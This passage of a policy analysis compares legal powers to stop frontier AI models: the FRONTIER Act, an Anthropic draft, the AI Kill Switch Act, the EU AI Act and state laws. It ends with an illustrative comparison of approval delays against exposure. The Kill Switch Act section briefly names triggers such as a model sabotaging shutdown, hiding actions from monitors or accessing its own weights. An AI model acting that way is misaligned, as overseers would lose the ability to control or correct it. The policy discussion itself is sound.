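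Correcting a mistaken order would take much longer. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have another 30 to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to hand over the evidence and show that it was adequate, but could choose the hearing officer. A provisional order could last 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional claims against it unless a final order followed. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended without a judge ruling on it.

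Anthropic would still have been better off in other ways. The order would have had to describe the source of the danger, the conditions for lifting the restrictions and any repair that would remove the risk. A final order would also have needed published reasons. It would have expired after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and Anthropic could have challenged it in federal court in Washington.

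The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending". One Secretary might wait for signs of an actual attack, while another might find an impending risk in any model that is good at hacking. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier. As introduced, the bill would let a developer leave a serious weakness unrepaired after its verifier reported it. The Commerce Department could order another assessment, but it could not restrict the model until the risk was imminent.

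Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. At the start of December, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and Trahan had not released the full text.

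### A judge, a kill switch and the Commission

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's October account of Anthropic's draft bill. To suspend a model, the government would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, and only the Commerce Department could ask for one. The thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage match the FRONTIER Act's, but the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

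This would make a repeat of the June order harder, which is in Anthropic's interest. It needn't be slow, because American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But judges have no testers of their own, so they would have to choose between the department's experts and the company's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

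The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security stop a model after particular incidents. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the secretary could act if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, concealed its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify. Orders would have to be proportionate, so the secretary might order the developer to disable only one ability. Developers would have to build the means to carry out these orders in advance, which would also speed up a shutdown under any other law.

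The bill leaves some large gaps. Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that outsiders can use, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face attack that prompted it. The bill also applies only if the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "system" means a single model, a new model would be exempt in the months when people know least about its dangers. The triggers mostly concern models that act against their developers' intentions, so they may not cover a terrorist who gets useful answers from a model working normally. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, although its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

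The European Commission already has the power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide, so people could use a model for months while a concern about it remained unresolved.

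| Power to stop a model | Who decides | Evidence required | Time before an order | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | None in an emergency | Department hearing, then federal court after a final order |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Foreseeable, imminent risk from a listed cause | Depends on the judge | In court |
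| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials | Request to the secretary |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Breach of duties, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | Usually at least 10 working days for the developer to respond | EU courts |

### Would several regimes recreate the queue?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

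Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework, report publicly on each new model by the time of release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design their own precautions while the government checks their claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later rules, because legislating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

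These laws don't make a developer wait for state approval, so they don't recreate the queues that a single licensing office would replace. But they do create duplicate paperwork. If Congress passed both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act and left the state laws in place, a developer might have to report one incident to three states and the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, under different definitions and deadlines. A shared portal could remove much of that duplication.

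A larger problem arises if several bodies can each stop a model. Suppose three bodies would each wrongly stop 10% of safe models. If their mistakes were independent, 27% of safe models would be interrupted, the same share that would be blocked if each body could instead veto a model before release. Developers would avoid the initial wait, but their customers couldn't rely on the product staying available.

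The July version of the FRONTIER Act is meant to prevent this at the federal level. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still avoid this limit by citing other grounds, such as the export controls behind the June order.

### Should federal law override the states?

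The July bill would also override some state law. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The clause on audits also covers any certification or "other approval" that a state might require before release to reduce catastrophic risk, so a state couldn't create its own deployment licence for that purpose.

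Supporters of preemption want developers to have one set of rules. One supporter, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), complained that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He thinks small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

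CCIA's economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that this figure relies on the association's own assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of three laws aimed at a handful of frontier developers.

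Opponents reply that the states acted because Congress didn't. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He objected to the three-year freeze on state laws in a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The preemption clause in the July bill has no end date. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

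Fiefia's frontier AI bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This supports his worry that the administration may block state rules before a federal law replaces them.

Trahan's November summary proposes a compromise called floor preemption, in which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which laws are more protective. It isn't obvious which law is more protective if, for example, one state requires faster incident reports and another requires fuller ones.

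A federal floor could also allow the state licences that the July text would forbid. If California required its own approval before release, few developers could forgo the state's market, so they would again have to wait for more than one authority. Congress could avoid this by letting states set stricter rules on disclosure, audits and penalties while reserving approvals and emergency suspensions for one federal body.

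### One model by two routes

The choice between prior approval and later action depends partly on how long each leaves people waiting or exposed. Suppose a developer seeking prior approval files as soon as it finishes a model. In the earlier example, which uses illustrative numbers, an office with four teams began the review after 11 days and took another 40 to finish it, including repairs. With three teams, the wait before the review was 98 days.

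Without prior approval, the developer spends 14 days on its own final tests and then releases the model. If the model is dangerous, somebody recognises this 30 days later. A department then takes five days to stop the model, while a procedure that requires a judge takes 15. The licensing office catches 80% of dangerous models before release and can stop the rest as quickly as the department. If the developer publishes the weights, people keep using their copies for at least a year.

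| Route | Days until public access | Average days of exposure to a dangerous hosted model | Average days of exposure in the first year if weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval, four teams | 51 | 7 | 73 |
| Prior approval, three teams | 138 | 7 | 73 |
| Later order from a department | 14 | 35 | 365 |
| Later order from a judge | 14 | 45 | 365 |

Suppose nine models in ten are safe. Compared with a department that can order a model stopped after release, the four-team office delays the nine safe models by a total of 333 days and prevents an average of 28 days' exposure to the dangerous one. For hosted models, prior approval is therefore better only if a day of exposure does at least 12 times as much harm as a day's delay to a safe model. With three teams, a day of exposure would have to do about 40 times as much harm. If the developer publishes the weights, a four-team office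 is worthwhile even if a day of exposure does only slightly more harm than a day's delay.

These ratios leave out safe models that the office wrongly refuses or a department wrongly stops. They also treat every day of exposure as equally harmful, although an attacker might do all the damage on the first day.

The time it takes to notice the danger matters most for hosted models. AISI's supply-chain findings on Astra took 25 days, so assuming 30 days is not unreasonable, but a careful criminal could hide misuse for much longer. If detection took 120 days, the ratio for the four-team office would fall from 12 to about 3. A staged release could reduce both the delay and the exposure.
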